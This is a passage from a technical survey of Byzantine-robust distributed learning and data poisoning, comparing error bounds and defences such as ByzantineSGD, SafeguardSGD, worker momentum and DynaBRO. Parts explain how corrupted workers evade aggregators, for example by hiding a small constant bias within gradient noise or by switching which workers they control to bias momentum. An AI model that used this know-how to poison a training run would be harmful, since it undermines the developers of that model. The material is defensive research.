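No method can achieve a lower order. The ten-worker example, in which nobody could tell which workers were honest, already gave the part with δζ². For the other part, Farhadkhani and colleagues use the same ambiguity within a dataset. Suppose no worker is fully corrupted, and every worker holds 360 zeros and 40 threes. With the loss ½(θ − x)² and ε = 10%, two explanations fit:

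- The adversary planted the threes. All honest examples are then zeros, and the best parameter is 0.
- The threes are honest, and the adversary planted 40 of the zeros. The honest examples are 320 zeros and 40 threes, and the best parameter is 1/3.

The honest variance is 0 in one case and 8/9 in the other, so both are allowed when σ = 1. The best compromise is θ = 1/6, with an excess loss of about 0.014. Querying more workers does not help, because they all hold copies of the same dataset. In general, the excess loss of the best compromise is (ε/(1 − ε)) · σ²/(8μ). An adversary who can corrupt both workers and examples can force the larger of the two floors, which is at least half their sum.

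The combined formula also explains the worked example. Even if all workers sample from the same distribution, their datasets of 400 examples differ by chance, so the variance between their averages is about σ²/m = 1/400. Substituting this for ζ² gives δζ² = 0.00025, whose square root is the 0.016 found above.

The upper and lower bounds match only up to a constant factor, as in the earlier results for Byzantine workers. At δ = ε = 10% and σ = ζ = μ = 1, the theorem allows a floor of 5.5, about 400 times the 0.014 from the example.

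Because both steps use the trimmed mean, the floor can also grow with the number of parameters. The lower bound uses a single parameter, so it does not show that this growth is necessary. A spectral filter at each worker would avoid the growth, but 400 examples with 10% contamination are enough for only about 40 parameters, so the filter is impractical for most models.

### Are fully poisoned workers worse?

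Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that, for the same share of bad data, fully poisoned workers do more harm than bad examples spread over all workers. Their reason is that the harm from spread-out examples, εσ²/μ, does not depend on heterogeneity, which is often large in practice.

That reason is not sufficient. When the corrupted fraction is the same in both models (δ = ε), poisoned workers are worse than poisoned examples only if the heterogeneity between workers (ζ) exceeds the variation within each worker's data (σ). The paper does not measure either quantity.

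A simple case shows how demanding this condition is. Suppose every example is 0 or 1, and the loss is again ½(θ − x)². If half the workers hold 70% ones and the other half hold 30%, ζ² is only 0.04 and σ² is 0.21, even though most people would call these data heterogeneous. The floor is then about five times as high for poisoned examples spread across workers as for poisoned workers. If the shares are 90% and 10%, ζ² is 0.16 and σ² is 0.09, so poisoned workers have the higher floor. The two floors are equal when the shares are about 85% and 15%.

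The claim is therefore plausible when each worker holds mostly one kind of data, such as a single class of images. Contaminated examples are the greater threat when each worker's data are nearly as varied as the whole dataset. The fractions also matter, since an adversary who can poison either 1% of the workers or 10% of everyone's examples does more harm through the workers only if ζ² is more than ten times σ².

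### Why some bounds contain δ and others δ²

The error was of order δ/√m in the word problem and σ√(δ/m) in the worked example with corrupted workers. Most bounds on the loss use the squared error, which is of order δ²/m in the first case and δσ²/m in the second. At 10% corruption and σ = 1, these differ by a factor of ten. They differ because the two problems rest on different assumptions about how extreme honest data can be.

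If only the variance is bounded, a few honest workers may report extreme values, as in the lower bound on training time for poisoned workers. Suppose an honest example is usually 0, but is 63 with probability 1/4,000, so its variance is about 1. Roughly one worker in ten sees a 63 among its 400 examples and reports an average of about 0.16, which is about three standard deviations from the mean. Ten corrupted workers could report the same average. The true mean differs by 0.016 depending on whether those workers are honest, which is exactly the error in the worked example.

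In the word problem, each example either belongs to a set S or does not, so one example can change a batch's share by at most 1/m. Honest batches are therefore almost never many standard deviations from the truth, and the adversary has to keep its batches equally close. A fraction δ of the workers, each a few standard deviations off, shifts the mean by about δ standard deviations instead of √δ. The same reasoning applies to single examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the errors for 10% corruption, σ = 1, m = 400 and workers with identical distributions are as follows.

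| What the adversary corrupts | Only the variance is bounded | Honest values are never, or almost never, extreme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples | σ√ε = 0.32 | σε = 0.10 |
| Workers | σ√(δ/m) = 0.016 | σδ/√m = 0.005 |

A bound with δ² therefore does not always reflect a better algorithm. For example, the 2018 analysis by Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li assumes that the noise of honest gradients stays within a fixed range, so its upper bound is not directly comparable with one that assumes only bounded variance. The same is true of the floors of order δ²ζ_max² that Peng and colleagues found for label poisoning, because ζ_max measures heterogeneity by the most unusual honest worker, which already limits how extreme an honest message can be.

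Well-behaved data help only if the method makes use of their good behavior, as Kamath and colleagues show for the word problem. The share of an honest batch that falls in S has variance p(1 − p)/m, where p is the true probability of S. A method that only checks that the variance is at most 1/(4m), its largest possible value, may accept a fraction δ of bad batches at a distance of order 1/√(δm). The resulting error is of order √(δ/m), the same as if only the variance were known. The spectral filter has the same limitation, because it stops as soon as the variance falls below a fixed multiple of σ².

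Their method instead compares the observed variance with p(1 − p)/m, the variance implied by its own estimate of p, and allows an excess of only about δ log(1/δ)/m. Bad batches at distance D add about δD² to the variance, so D can be at most of order √(log(1/δ)/m), and the error is of order δ√(log(1/δ)/m). If 1% of batches are corrupted and each batch has 400 examples, this reduces the error from about 0.005 to 0.001, again ignoring constants.

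This check works because the mean of a yes-or-no outcome determines its variance. A gradient's mean does not determine its variance, and gradients in large models often contain extreme values. The bounds with δ are therefore safer for planning training, unless the developer has evidence that honest gradients stay within a narrow range.

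## Whether the same workers stay corrupted from round to round

In the comparison of 100 workers with 400 examples each, corrupted workers did less harm than contaminated examples because the adversary could not alter the honest workers' averages. This requires the same workers to stay honest while they average. The adversary controls the same f workers in every round under fixed corruption, but may control different workers from round to round under changing corruption, though never more than f at once.

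Fixed corruption helps the defender, who can average each worker's messages over many rounds. Suppose the true gradient is 0 and honest messages scatter around it with standard deviation σ = 1. A corrupted worker that always sends 1 does not stand out in any single round, since many honest messages lie just as far from 0. But after 100 rounds, an honest worker's average message has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the corrupted worker's average is ten standard deviations from 0. To stay hidden for T rounds, a corrupted worker has to keep its average bias to about σ/√T. A share δ of such workers can then shift the overall average by only about δσ/√T, which shrinks towards zero as T grows.

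### ByzantineSGD: excluding workers by their record

Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, built a training method for convex losses on this idea. Each honest worker computes the gradient of one fresh example per round, and all of them draw from the same distribution. No honest gradient may ever lie further than σ_max from the true gradient, and the parameters must stay within a distance r of the starting point θ_0. The server keeps two running totals for each worker i:

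- B_i is the sum of all gradients the worker has sent.
- A_i is the sum of the products ⟨g_{i,t}, θ_t − θ_0⟩. It records how far each gradient pointed along the path that training had taken so far.

Dividing by the number of rounds turns both totals into running averages. Round t then goes as follows:

1. The server updates the totals with the new messages.
2. It determines a typical value of each total. For A_i this is the median. For B_i, which is a vector, it takes the total of any worker that lies close to the totals of more than half the workers.
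3. It permanently excludes every worker whose A_i is more than 4rσ_max√T from the typical value, or whose B_i is more than 4σ_max√T away. (Both thresholds also contain the square root of a logarithm.)
4. It also excludes any worker whose current message lies more than 4σ_max from a typical message of the round. This catches single enormous messages.
5. It adds up the remaining gradients, divides by n and steps against the result.

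An honest worker's random errors partly cancel, so its totals stray from their expected values only by about the square root of the number of rounds. With high probability, the server therefore never excludes an honest worker. A constant bias adds up in proportion to the number of rounds and eventually crosses the threshold for exclusion.

The server needs both totals because it does not know the optimum θ*. The harm a corrupted worker does depends on the sum of ⟨g_{i,t} − ∇Q(θ_t), θ_t − θ*⟩ over all rounds. The vector θ_t − θ* is the sum of θ_t − θ_0, which changes from round to round, and θ_0 − θ*, which is fixed. A_i limits the harm from the first part, and B_i limits the harm from the second. Without A_i, a corrupted worker could push θ up whenever it was above its starting value and down whenever it was below. These pushes might cancel in B_i, but they would all have the same sign in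 A_i.

Some corrupted workers may pass every test, but only by keeping their harm small. After T rounds, the excess loss is at most of the order of

Lr²/T + rσ_max/√(nT) + δrσ_max/√T,

up to logarithms. If L, r and σ_max are constants, reaching an excess loss of a takes a number of rounds of the order of

1/a + 1/(a²n) + δ²/a².

Every term in the excess loss vanishes as T grows, so there is no error floor. With 100 workers, 10 of them corrupted, and a = 0.001, the three terms in the number of rounds are 1,000, 10,000 and 10,000, so the adversary roughly doubles the training time. Alistarh and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid the δ²/a² term. For a strongly convex loss, that term becomes δ²/(μa).

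Instead of keeping a record, a server could have every worker average a large batch of gradients in each round and compare the averages right away. Alistarh and colleagues calculate that this takes about 1/a² gradients per worker in each of at least 1/a rounds. In the example, that is a billion gradients per worker, compared with about 21,000 for ByzantineSGD. They contrast this with contaminated samples, which limit accuracy no matter how many samples one takes.

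A longer record reduces the noise but not the heterogeneity between honest workers, so an error floor of order δζ²/μ remains even when the same workers stay corrupted. The theorems below avoid this floor by assuming, as ByzantineSGD does, that honest workers draw from the same distribution.

### SafeguardSGD for losses that are not convex

The argument for A_i relies on convexity, so *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) replaces it. The paper's method, SafeguardSGD, adds up each worker's gradients over two windows of recent rounds, one short and one long, and restarts each sum from zero when its window is full. The server permanently excludes a worker if either sum lies too far from the typical one, and averages the gradients of the others.

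SafeguardSGD needs on the order of (δ² + 1/n) · Q0/a² rounds, where Q0 is again the excess loss at the start, to reach a point with ‖∇Q‖² at most a. One window is enough for this. With both windows and random noise added to every step, the method also avoids saddle points, but the bound on the number of rounds grows by a factor of d, the number of parameters. In tests with deep networks, it generally trained faster and more accurately than earlier defences, even under attacks that the researchers had designed to slow it down.

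Both methods assume a hard limit on the noise of honest gradients. Permanent exclusion is also risky because a machine with a brief fault never returns. SafeguardSGD has a variant that readmits every worker when a window ends, but the results then depend on the window length.

### What happens if the server ignores who sent what

Most robust aggregators use only the current round's messages. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) proves that such methods keep a permanent error even if all honest workers draw from the same distribution. The theorem covers every method whose result does not depend on which worker sent which message in each round. These methods include the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, when the server applies them to the current gradients. The theorem also applies if the server averages its own past steps, because those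 steps contain no information about individual senders.

For any such method, there is a strongly convex loss on which the expected excess loss stays at least of the order of δσ²/μ. The proof uses two explanations that the method cannot tell apart. With 400 workers, up to 40 of them corrupted, these are:

- All workers are honest. Each gradient is μθ with probability 59/60 and μθ − 7.7σ with probability 1/60. The rare large values shift the best parameter to 0.13σ/μ.
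- Every honest gradient is exactly μθ, so the best parameter is 0. The adversary controls 40 workers and lets some of them send μθ − 7.7σ in each round, as often as this value would occur under the other explanation.

In both cases, about seven messages per round contain the large value and everything else is identical, so more rounds do not help. The point halfway between the two parameters has an excess loss of δσ²/(48μ), or 0.002σ²/μ, whichever explanation is true.

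The explanations differ only in which workers send the large values. If all the workers are honest, each should send one or two in 100 rounds. If the adversary is sending them through 40 corrupted workers, those workers send about 17 each and the other 360 send none. A server that keeps a record of what each worker sends would quickly detect this pattern.

The theorem requires f ≥ 4(1 + log T), so that the honest workers are unlikely to produce more than f large values in any round. With f = 40 corrupted workers, it covers about 8,000 rounds, and with 60 it covers a million.

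When the server keeps records, the adversary has to make each corrupted worker look plausible over the whole run. The lower bound for poisoned workers covers this case, and its noise error falls in proportion to δσ²/(μT) instead of staying at δσ²/μ.

Real attacks similarly hide in the noise. The corrupted workers agree on a small shift and send it every round, keeping their messages close enough to the honest ones that the aggregator accepts them. Honest errors point in random directions, so over 10,000 rounds they add up to only about 100σ, while a constant bias of 0.1σ adds up to 1,000σ. The parameters drift until the true gradient is large enough to offset the bias. If the loss is nearly flat, that happens only far from the optimum, which is why the floor grows as μ shrinks.

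### Momentum as a record that workers keep themselves

Karimireddy and colleagues propose worker momentum as a defence, the same running average of past gradients that honest workers used in the trimmed-mean method of 2024. With β = 0.99, a worker averages roughly its last 100 gradients, which reduces the spread of honest messages to less than a tenth of σ. A corrupted worker can still send anything, but a bias of σ/2 that was undetectable among single gradients now lies far outside the range of honest messages.

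The server can still use an aggregator without memory, because each honest message already carries its sender's history. It also never has to permanently exclude a worker. But the averaging has to happen before aggregation. If the server instead applies momentum to its own aggregated steps, the noise in the honest messages is still present when the aggregator has to distinguish them from the corrupted ones, and the permanent error remains.

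With a suitable robust aggregator, the average of ‖∇Q‖² over T rounds is of the order of

√(LQ0 · σ²(1/n + δ)/T).

The error again has no floor, but the memory has to span on the order of √T rounds, where T is the length of training. The bound assumes only that the noise has bounded variance, so the adversary's contribution to the number of rounds is proportional to δ, not δ² as for SafeguardSGD. Momentum that corrects for outdated gradients improves the dependence on T from 1/√T to 1/T^{2/3}.

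Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, a residual network and four attacks. Five workers were corrupted in three of the attacks, and eleven in the other. Momentum generally improved all the aggregators, and centred clipping did best in almost every test. Against the two attacks designed to build up over time, it came very close to matching training without an attack. These results go beyond the theorem for centred clipping, which covers at most 10% corruption and contains a constant of 4,000. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) also uses momentum, but applies it twice so that each message carries more information from earlier rounds.

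### If different workers are corrupted in every round

A record is useful only if a worker's past behaviour predicts its present behaviour. Karimireddy and colleagues remark that their lower bound applies to all algorithms if the corrupted workers may change in every round. In the example with 400 workers, the adversary can choose new workers at random to send the large values in each round. The pattern of senders is then the same as if everyone were honest, so the record does not help distinguish an attack from honest behaviour.

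Their answer is to register all participants in advance, so that nobody can pose as someone else or take part under several names. Developers of new systems still rely on fixed identities. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for private training without a central server and assumes that the adversary chooses its machines before the protocol starts. Public keys authenticate the connections between machines. A key can confirm that a message comes from the same machine as before, but not whether that machine has since been broken into or become faulty.

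Letting the corrupted workers change from round to round also connects the two traditions. Suppose each message is corrupted independently with probability δ, and the adversary chooses the distribution from which corrupted messages are drawn. This is Huber contamination with ε = δ, applied to messages instead of stored examples. After T rounds, the server has received nT gradients, of which an expected fraction δ are corrupted, and it cannot use the senders' identities to tell which ones.

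The error floors also match. The server can estimate the gradient only to within order σ√δ, which leaves an excess loss of order δσ²/μ, compared with εσ²/μ for contaminated examples. The error of the gradient estimator by Prasad and colleagues likewise contains a term proportional to √ε that more samples do not remove. Corrupted workers are therefore easier to resist than contaminated examples only to the extent that the same workers stay corrupted from round to round.

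### Occasional switches

Many real systems lie between these extremes. Volunteers' computers fail and recover, a software update may open or close a security hole, and an adversary may release a machine to avoid detection. In *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) studied how many such changes a defence can tolerate.

Worker momentum with a long memory is vulnerable when the adversary keeps switching which workers it controls. Suppose momentum averages over about 100 rounds, and every few rounds the adversary takes over a different third of the workers. While it controls a worker, it feeds biased gradients into that worker's momentum. The worker then goes back to computing honestly, but the bias takes about another hundred rounds to fade. Soon the momenta of all workers are biased in the same direction. No aggregator can then find a majority of unbiased momenta,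 even though two thirds of the workers are honest in any given round. Dorfman and colleagues constructed an attack that accounts for this fading and can defeat worker momentum with switches in only about √T of the T rounds.

Their own method, DynaBRO, gathers the evidence it needs within a single round:

1. The server draws a whole number J, which equals 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on.
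2. Each worker computes 2^J gradients on different examples at the current parameters.
3. For each worker, the server takes the first gradient, the average of the first half and the average of all 2^J.
4. It applies a robust aggregator to each of these three sets, which gives three estimates, G_first, G_half and G_all.
5. It steps against G_first + 2^J · (G_all − G_half). If 2^J exceeds T, it uses only G_first.

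The last step corrects a small-batch estimate with an occasional large-batch one. A correction at level J occurs with probability 1/2^J and has weight 2^J, so the two factors cancel on average. When the corrections are summed over all levels, their intermediate terms cancel, and the average step is the same as if every worker had used a batch of about T examples in each round. A batch that large leaves almost no noise to disguise the adversary's corruptions. Computing it in every round would take T² gradients per worker over the whole run, whereas DynaBRO needs on the order of T log T. For T = 10,000, this is at most about 20 gradients per round on average.

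The following table compares how much history each method uses, without constant factors.

| Method | Gradients from one worker that matter at once | For T = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ByzantineSGD | T | 10,000 |
| SafeguardSGD | T^{5/8} | 316 |
| Worker momentum | √T | 100 |
| DynaBRO | log T, on average | 13 |

DynaBRO keeps no record from one round to the next, so it is not harmed however often the set of corrupted workers changes between rounds. This is consistent with the impossibility result for corrupted workers that change every round, because that result allows each worker only one gradient per round. DynaBRO still needs workers to stay honest while they compute a batch.

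A switch during a round is more dangerous. It can make G_all and G_half differ by a large amount, which the server then multiplies by 2^J. In an undisturbed round, this difference should shrink in proportion to 1/√(2^J). The server therefore checks it and falls back on G_first if the difference is too large. If s is the number of rounds with a switch inside them, the average of ‖∇Q‖² is of the order of

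σ_max · √(LQ0γ/T) + σ_max² · γs/T,

up to logarithms, where γ = 2κ + 1/n and κ is the aggregator's robustness coefficient. The first term is the error under fixed corruption. The second stays below it as long as s is at most of the order of √(T/γ). With 10,000 rounds, 100 workers and κ = 0.1, that is about 200 rounds if one ignores the remaining constants. With more switches, the error grows in proportion to s, but it still vanishes in the long run if the share s/T does. If a constant share of rounds contains a switch, a floor appears.

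Dorfman and colleagues also give a variant that does not require the value of δ. It achieves the faster rate with δ² in place of δ, but tolerates only about √((δ² + 1/n)T) such rounds before this rate worsens, or about 14 in the same example. They leave open whether every method that adapts to an unknown δ must tolerate fewer switches.

The researchers tested DynaBRO on MNIST with 17 workers, eight of which were corrupted and reversed their gradients. They chose a new random set of eight every K rounds and gave all methods the same total number of gradients. DynaBRO's accuracy remained stable for every K they tried, down to 5. Momentum with β = 0.99 already failed at K = 100, while β = 0.9 still worked well at K = 20. This fits the theory, because momentum averages over about 100 rounds with β = 0.99 and about 10 with β = 0.9.

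In a second test on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, each worker could become corrupted at random for a fixed number of rounds. Momentum with β = 0.9 did slightly better than DynaBRO when about 9% of the workers were corrupted at a time on average, but DynaBRO did much better when the average was about a third and some rounds had a corrupted majority. So momentum with a moderate memory may be the better choice if periods of corruption are short and rare. These tests left out the check on the difference between G_all and G_half, so they do not show how well it works in practice. The theory assumes bounded noise, and extending it directly to workers with different data gives weaker bounds than necessary.

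### When only some workers take part

The corrupted share of participants can also fluctuate if the server selects only a few workers for each round. Suppose 30 of 100 workers are corrupted throughout, and the server picks ten at random for each round. Corrupted workers then form a majority in about 4% of rounds. Over 100 rounds, the chance of at least one such majority is 98%.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) concludes that local momentum with robust aggregation fails in this setting, because no aggregator that uses only one round's messages can handle a corrupted majority. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) reports an MNIST experiment in which half the workers took part in each step. The coordinate-wise median collapsed under two attacks and fluctuated under label flipping, whereas the geometric median and Krum did not fail. The researchers attribute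 this to the changing share of corrupted workers among those selected. But the same workers still stay corrupted from round to round here, so a server that kept each worker's past messages would have useful evidence even when most of the selected workers are corrupted.

### A shared pool with a few bad examples

The set of corrupted workers can change from round to round even if every machine works correctly. Suppose a developer keeps all examples in one shared pool, 0.1% of them are bad, and every worker draws a random batch in each round. Different workers will then get bad examples in different rounds. A worker that draws 512 examples gets at least one bad example with probability 1 − 0.999^512, or about 40%, and a worker that draws 1,024 does so with probability of about 64%.

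If every worker with a bad example counts as corrupted, the expected share of corrupted workers passes one half at a batch size of 693. Even with 100 workers and batches of 512, at least half the workers are affected in about 3% of rounds. The next table shows the gradient error that a robust aggregator would have to allow for if the average share of workers is affected and the aggregator has the smallest possible coefficient, κ = f/(n − 2f).

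| Batch size | Share of workers affected | Error allowed by the worker bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 3% | 0.032σ |
| 128 | 12% | 0.035σ |
| 512 | 40% | 0.063σ |
| 1,024 | 64% | No bound |

Counting examples instead gives an error of σ√ε, or 0.032σ, for any batch size. The two methods agree for small batches because the share of affected workers is about ε times the batch size and the variance of an honest batch is σ² divided by the batch size, so their product is about εσ². For large batches, the worker bound is too pessimistic because it assumes the adversary wrote the whole message even when only one example in a thousand is bad.

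Momentum does not remove this error. If workers average their last 100 batches of 32, each message depends on about 3,200 examples, and 96% of the workers have at least one bad example in their average. Averaging dilutes each bad example, but new ones keep arriving at the same rate, so their combined effect on the mean stays the same.

DynaBRO cannot remove the error either. Dorfman and colleagues mention that poisoned data may make some of a worker's gradients bad and leave others clean. But even if 100 workers draw only two examples each, 18% of rounds contain a bad example. That is 1,800 out of 10,000 rounds, and DynaBRO can tolerate only about 200 without losing accuracy.

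### Poison that returns in every epoch

Training usually makes many passes, called epochs, through the same dataset. If the adversary has poisoned the local datasets of f workers, the same workers stay corrupted, so their records are useful. But the records stop improving once each worker has gone through its m examples, because later epochs only repeat them. For workers with identical distributions, this leaves an error of order σ√(δ/m), as in the comparison of 100 workers. ByzantineSGD and worker momentum can reduce the error to zero only because their theorems assume that honest workers get fresh examples in every round.

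When workers draw from a shared pool, the same bad examples stay in the pool, but the workers that draw them change. With a million examples and 100 workers that each draw 512 per round, an epoch takes about 20 rounds. If the developer reshuffles the pool after each epoch, each bad example comes up about once every 20 rounds, usually for a different worker.

A defender could keep a record for each example instead of each worker. This may help find an example that looked harmless early in training and stands out later, as happened when Sever filtered spam in several rounds. But seeing the same example again gives no independent evidence about whether it is genuine. In the earlier dataset of 360 zeros and 40 threes, both explanations would still be equally plausible after a hundred epochs, so the floor remains however long training continues.

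## What an adversary gains by seeing the data and reacting to it

An omniscient adversary can see the honest data before it decides what to corrupt, and it can watch training and change its attack along the way. An adversary under strong contamination has only the first of these powers, a Byzantine worker has both, and a poisoned worker has neither.

An adversary that sees the data mainly forces the defender to collect more examples. An adversary that reacts to training can make the finished model less accurate on new data, but the proven difference is modest unless nearly half the workers are corrupted.

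### An attack that works only if the adversary has seen the sample

*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an adversary's success depends on seeing the sample. An algorithm receives the results of many fair coin tosses and answers "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With 10,000 tosses, the number of heads typically varies by about 50 in either direction, so the chance of a "yes" is about 1%.

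Suppose an adversary controls 1% of 10,000 coin tosses, and a test returns "yes" when the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An oblivious adversary can make heads slightly more or less common, but the exact count stays just as unpredictable and the chance of a "yes" stays near 1%. An adaptive adversary counts the heads first. It never needs to change more than 50 tosses to reach a multiple of 100, and it may change 100, so it can force a "yes" every time.

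Blanc and colleagues describe the difference between oblivious and adaptive adversaries as one of quantifier order. An algorithm facing an oblivious adversary must withstand each possible corruption on most samples, whereas one facing an adaptive adversary must, on most samples, withstand every possible corruption. The second requirement can fail even when the first holds, because nearly every sample may be vulnerable to a different corruption.

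The proposed defence is subsampling. The developer collects a million tosses instead of 10,000, and the adversary looks at all of them and changes 1%. The developer then runs the algorithm on 10,000 tosses picked at random. When making these changes, the adversary does not know which tosses will be picked, so the number of heads among them again varies by about 50, and the chance of a "yes" returns to about 1%.

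This works in general because a random subsample of a corrupted sample resembles a fresh sample from a corrupted distribution. An oblivious adversary can produce only the second kind of sample. The resemblance is obvious if the large sample contains every possible example at about its frequency in the true distribution. Nobody can collect that many photographs, for example, so the question is how much smaller the large sample can be while the resemblance still holds.

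### The price in sample size

Blanc and colleagues showed that any algorithm that withstands Huber contamination also withstands an adversary who sees the sample but can only add examples to it, provided the developer subsamples from a polynomially larger sample. Deng and co-authors had found in 2021 that a standard method for selecting the relevant features in a regression often fails if the adversary sees the data but succeeds otherwise. The theorem implies that, with subsampling, the method would succeed even when the adversary sees the data.

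Statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, do not need subsampling. Every algorithm that Blanc and colleagues knew to have proven robustness to adversarial noise could be written in this form.

*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026) extends the result to all algorithms and all the usual types of corruption. It defines each type by a cost for turning one example into another, and it limits the adversary to an average cost of 1 per example. Under strong contamination, every change has cost 1/ε, so the adversary can change at most a fraction ε of the examples. If the adversary may falsify only labels, changing a label has cost 1/ε and changing the features has infinite cost.

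Let D be the number of versions of an example that the adversary can choose from, including the original. If an algorithm uses m examples against an oblivious adversary, then a sample of order

m⁴ · (ln D)²/τ⁴

is large enough for subsampling to work against the adaptive one. The highest probability with which the adversary can bring about any particular result then differs by at most τ between the two cases.

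These sample sizes are far too large to be practical. For m = 1,000, τ = 0.1 and an adversary who can only keep or delete examples (D = 2), the formula gives about five quadrillion examples, ignoring constant factors. If the adversary can replace a CIFAR-10 photograph with any other image of the same size, the requirement is about 600 million times larger. Blanc and Valiant nevertheless recommend that practitioners try subsampling, which is simple and may work with much smaller samples than the theorem requires.

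Some increase in the number of examples needed is unavoidable when the adversary is adaptive. Blanc and Valiant consider the task of estimating the size of an unknown set, to within a constant factor, from items drawn uniformly from it. A sample of 10,000 has about 50 repeats if the set contains a million items and about 100 if it contains half a million, so the number of repeats can be used to estimate the size. An adversary who may delete 1% of the sample after seeing it can remove all the repeats in either case, leaving only distinct items. An oblivious adversary cannot pick out the repeats in advance. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the largest possible set size against an oblivious adversary, and in proportion to that size against an adaptive one.

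These theorems concern only the number of examples. With unlimited data, an adaptive adversary can force no larger error than an oblivious one. This agrees with the error floor for contaminated examples, which is of the same order for both adversaries.

The equivalence can fail if there are infinitely many possible examples. Blanc and Valiant cite a later construction of a learning task in which a finite sample is enough against an oblivious adversary who adds examples, but no finite sample is enough against an adaptive one. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so D is finite in practice, though it can be enormous.

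### Testing whether a mean is zero

The extra samples are also necessary in a standard statistics problem. Canonne and colleagues study how to decide whether Gaussian data in d dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction, have mean zero or a mean at least Δ from zero. Without an adversary, this takes on the order of √d/Δ² examples, far fewer than the d/Δ² needed to estimate the mean. The usual test adds up the examples and checks whether the sum is unusually long.

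One bad example can make this test give the wrong answer if the adversary has seen the others. Suppose there are 20,000 examples in a million dimensions and the true mean has length 0.5. The mean then adds about 100 million to the squared length of the sum. An adaptive adversary can add about 280 million by replacing one example with a vector of ordinary length that points in the same direction as the sum of the others. An oblivious adversary does not know this direction, and a vector chosen in advance typically changes the squared length by only about a thousandth as much.

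Better tests exist for both adversaries. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible test needs the following numbers of examples when ε is sufficiently far below Δ:

- against an adaptive adversary, the larger of √d/Δ² and dε²/Δ⁴;
- against an oblivious adversary, the largest of √d/Δ², dε³/Δ⁴ and the smaller of d^{2/3}ε^{2/3}/Δ^{8/3} and dε/Δ².

With a million dimensions, 1% contamination and Δ = 0.1, about 1,000,000 examples are needed against an adaptive adversary and 215,000 against an oblivious one. As the number of dimensions grows, the ratio approaches 1/ε, which is 100 here. Canonne and colleagues show that just as many examples are needed against an adaptive adversary that can only add examples, not delete them.

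They conclude that keeping training data secret could be a partial defence against poisoning, while Blanc and Valiant conclude from their theorem that secrecy adds little robustness. The two results are compatible because a hundredfold reduction can matter greatly to a developer and still be only a polynomial factor.

The saving may also be unachievable in practice, because the test that needs fewer examples against an oblivious adversary relies on a filtering step for which no efficient algorithm is known. Canonne and colleagues give a fast test that matches the best possible sample size against an adaptive adversary, and evidence that no efficient test can use fewer examples even under Huber contamination. If that evidence is right, a developer with realistic computing power would need as many examples whether or not the adversary had seen the data.

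### When a slightly larger budget is as good as seeing the sample

Seeing the sample helps the adversary much less in the simpler problem of choosing between two fully known distributions. In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) compare an adaptive adversary who controls a share ε of the sample with an oblivious one who controls a share between 0.99ε and 1.01ε. They prove that the numbers of examples needed against the two differ by at most a constant factor. The same holds for any other fixed margin in place of 1%, although the constant depends on the margin.

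The best test for telling two distributions apart scores each example by how strongly it favours one over the other, caps the extreme scores at both ends, and adds them up. The worst an adversary can do to one example is to move its score from one cap to the other. An adaptive adversary, which sees the data, can do this to its full quota of examples every time. An oblivious adversary, which doesn't, can plan to change examples that would have scored highest, but the number it hits varies by chance. In a large sample, this variation matters so little that the oblivious adversary can make up for it by corrupting a 1% larger share of the examples.

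The comparison changes if both adversaries have exactly the same share, because a tiny increase in ε can greatly raise the number of examples needed. Suppose a test must tell two distributions apart and be wrong in at most about 10% of cases. One outcome occurs once in 100,000 draws under the first distribution and never under the second. The only other difference is a coin whose chance of heads differs by 0.005 percentage points.

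- An oblivious adversary who may delete nine draws in a million can remove 90% of the rare outcomes. About 2.3 million draws are then enough to see at least one of them with 90% probability.
- With the same limit, an adaptive adversary may delete 20 of these 2.3 million draws. The sample contains 23 rare outcomes on average, but about 30% of samples contain no more than 20, and the adversary can then delete them all. The test needs about 16 million draws to rule this out with sufficient probability.
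- If the limit rises to ten in a million, even an oblivious adversary can delete every rare outcome. The test then has to rely on the coin, which takes more than a billion draws.

In this example, the defender therefore loses a factor of seven when the adversary sees the sample, but a factor of several hundred when corruption rises by a ninth. Vallinayagam and colleagues also show that a test designed for slightly too little contamination can do no better than guessing. Developers rarely know ε to within a few per cent, so their uncertainty about it may matter more than whether the adversary has seen the data.

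Mean testing behaves differently because the squared length of a sum depends on every pair of examples. An adversary who sees the data can choose each bad example for its relation to all the others, just as an adversary who deletes repeats exploits relations between examples. Neither can do this when the statistic is a sum of separate, capped scores. Robust gradient estimates are closer to such a sum, which helps explain why seeing the sample adds so little to the damage in training.

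### Comparing two training runs that differ in one example

In all these results, the adversary acts only once, before the algorithm starts. Byzantine workers can act in every round, after seeing what the honest workers have sent. Boudou and colleagues examine how this affects the model's performance on new data.

The analysis splits the excess loss on new data into two parts. The optimisation error is how far the trained model's loss on the honest training examples is above the lowest possible. The generalisation error is how much higher the model's loss is on new data than on those examples. The analysis bounds the generalisation error using uniform stability, which measures how much a single honest example can affect the result.

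Let S and S′ be two versions of the honest training data that differ in one example, and let A(S) and A(S′) be the models that training produces from them. Uniform stability is the largest possible value, over all such pairs and all test examples z, of the expected difference

ℓ(A(S); z) − ℓ(A(S′); z),

where ℓ is the loss. A small value means that no single example matters much. The expected generalisation error can never exceed this value in size. The reason is that replacing a training example with a fresh one turns the old example into new data for the model, so the difference between the model's loss on seen and unseen examples cannot be larger than the effect of one replacement.

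Boudou and colleagues assume a smooth, convex loss whose gradient on any example has length at most C. They use a robust aggregator called SMEA ("smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging"). In each round, it selects the set of n − f messages whose largest variance along any direction is smallest, then averages them. If the model has only one parameter, these are the n − f numbers with the smallest variance.

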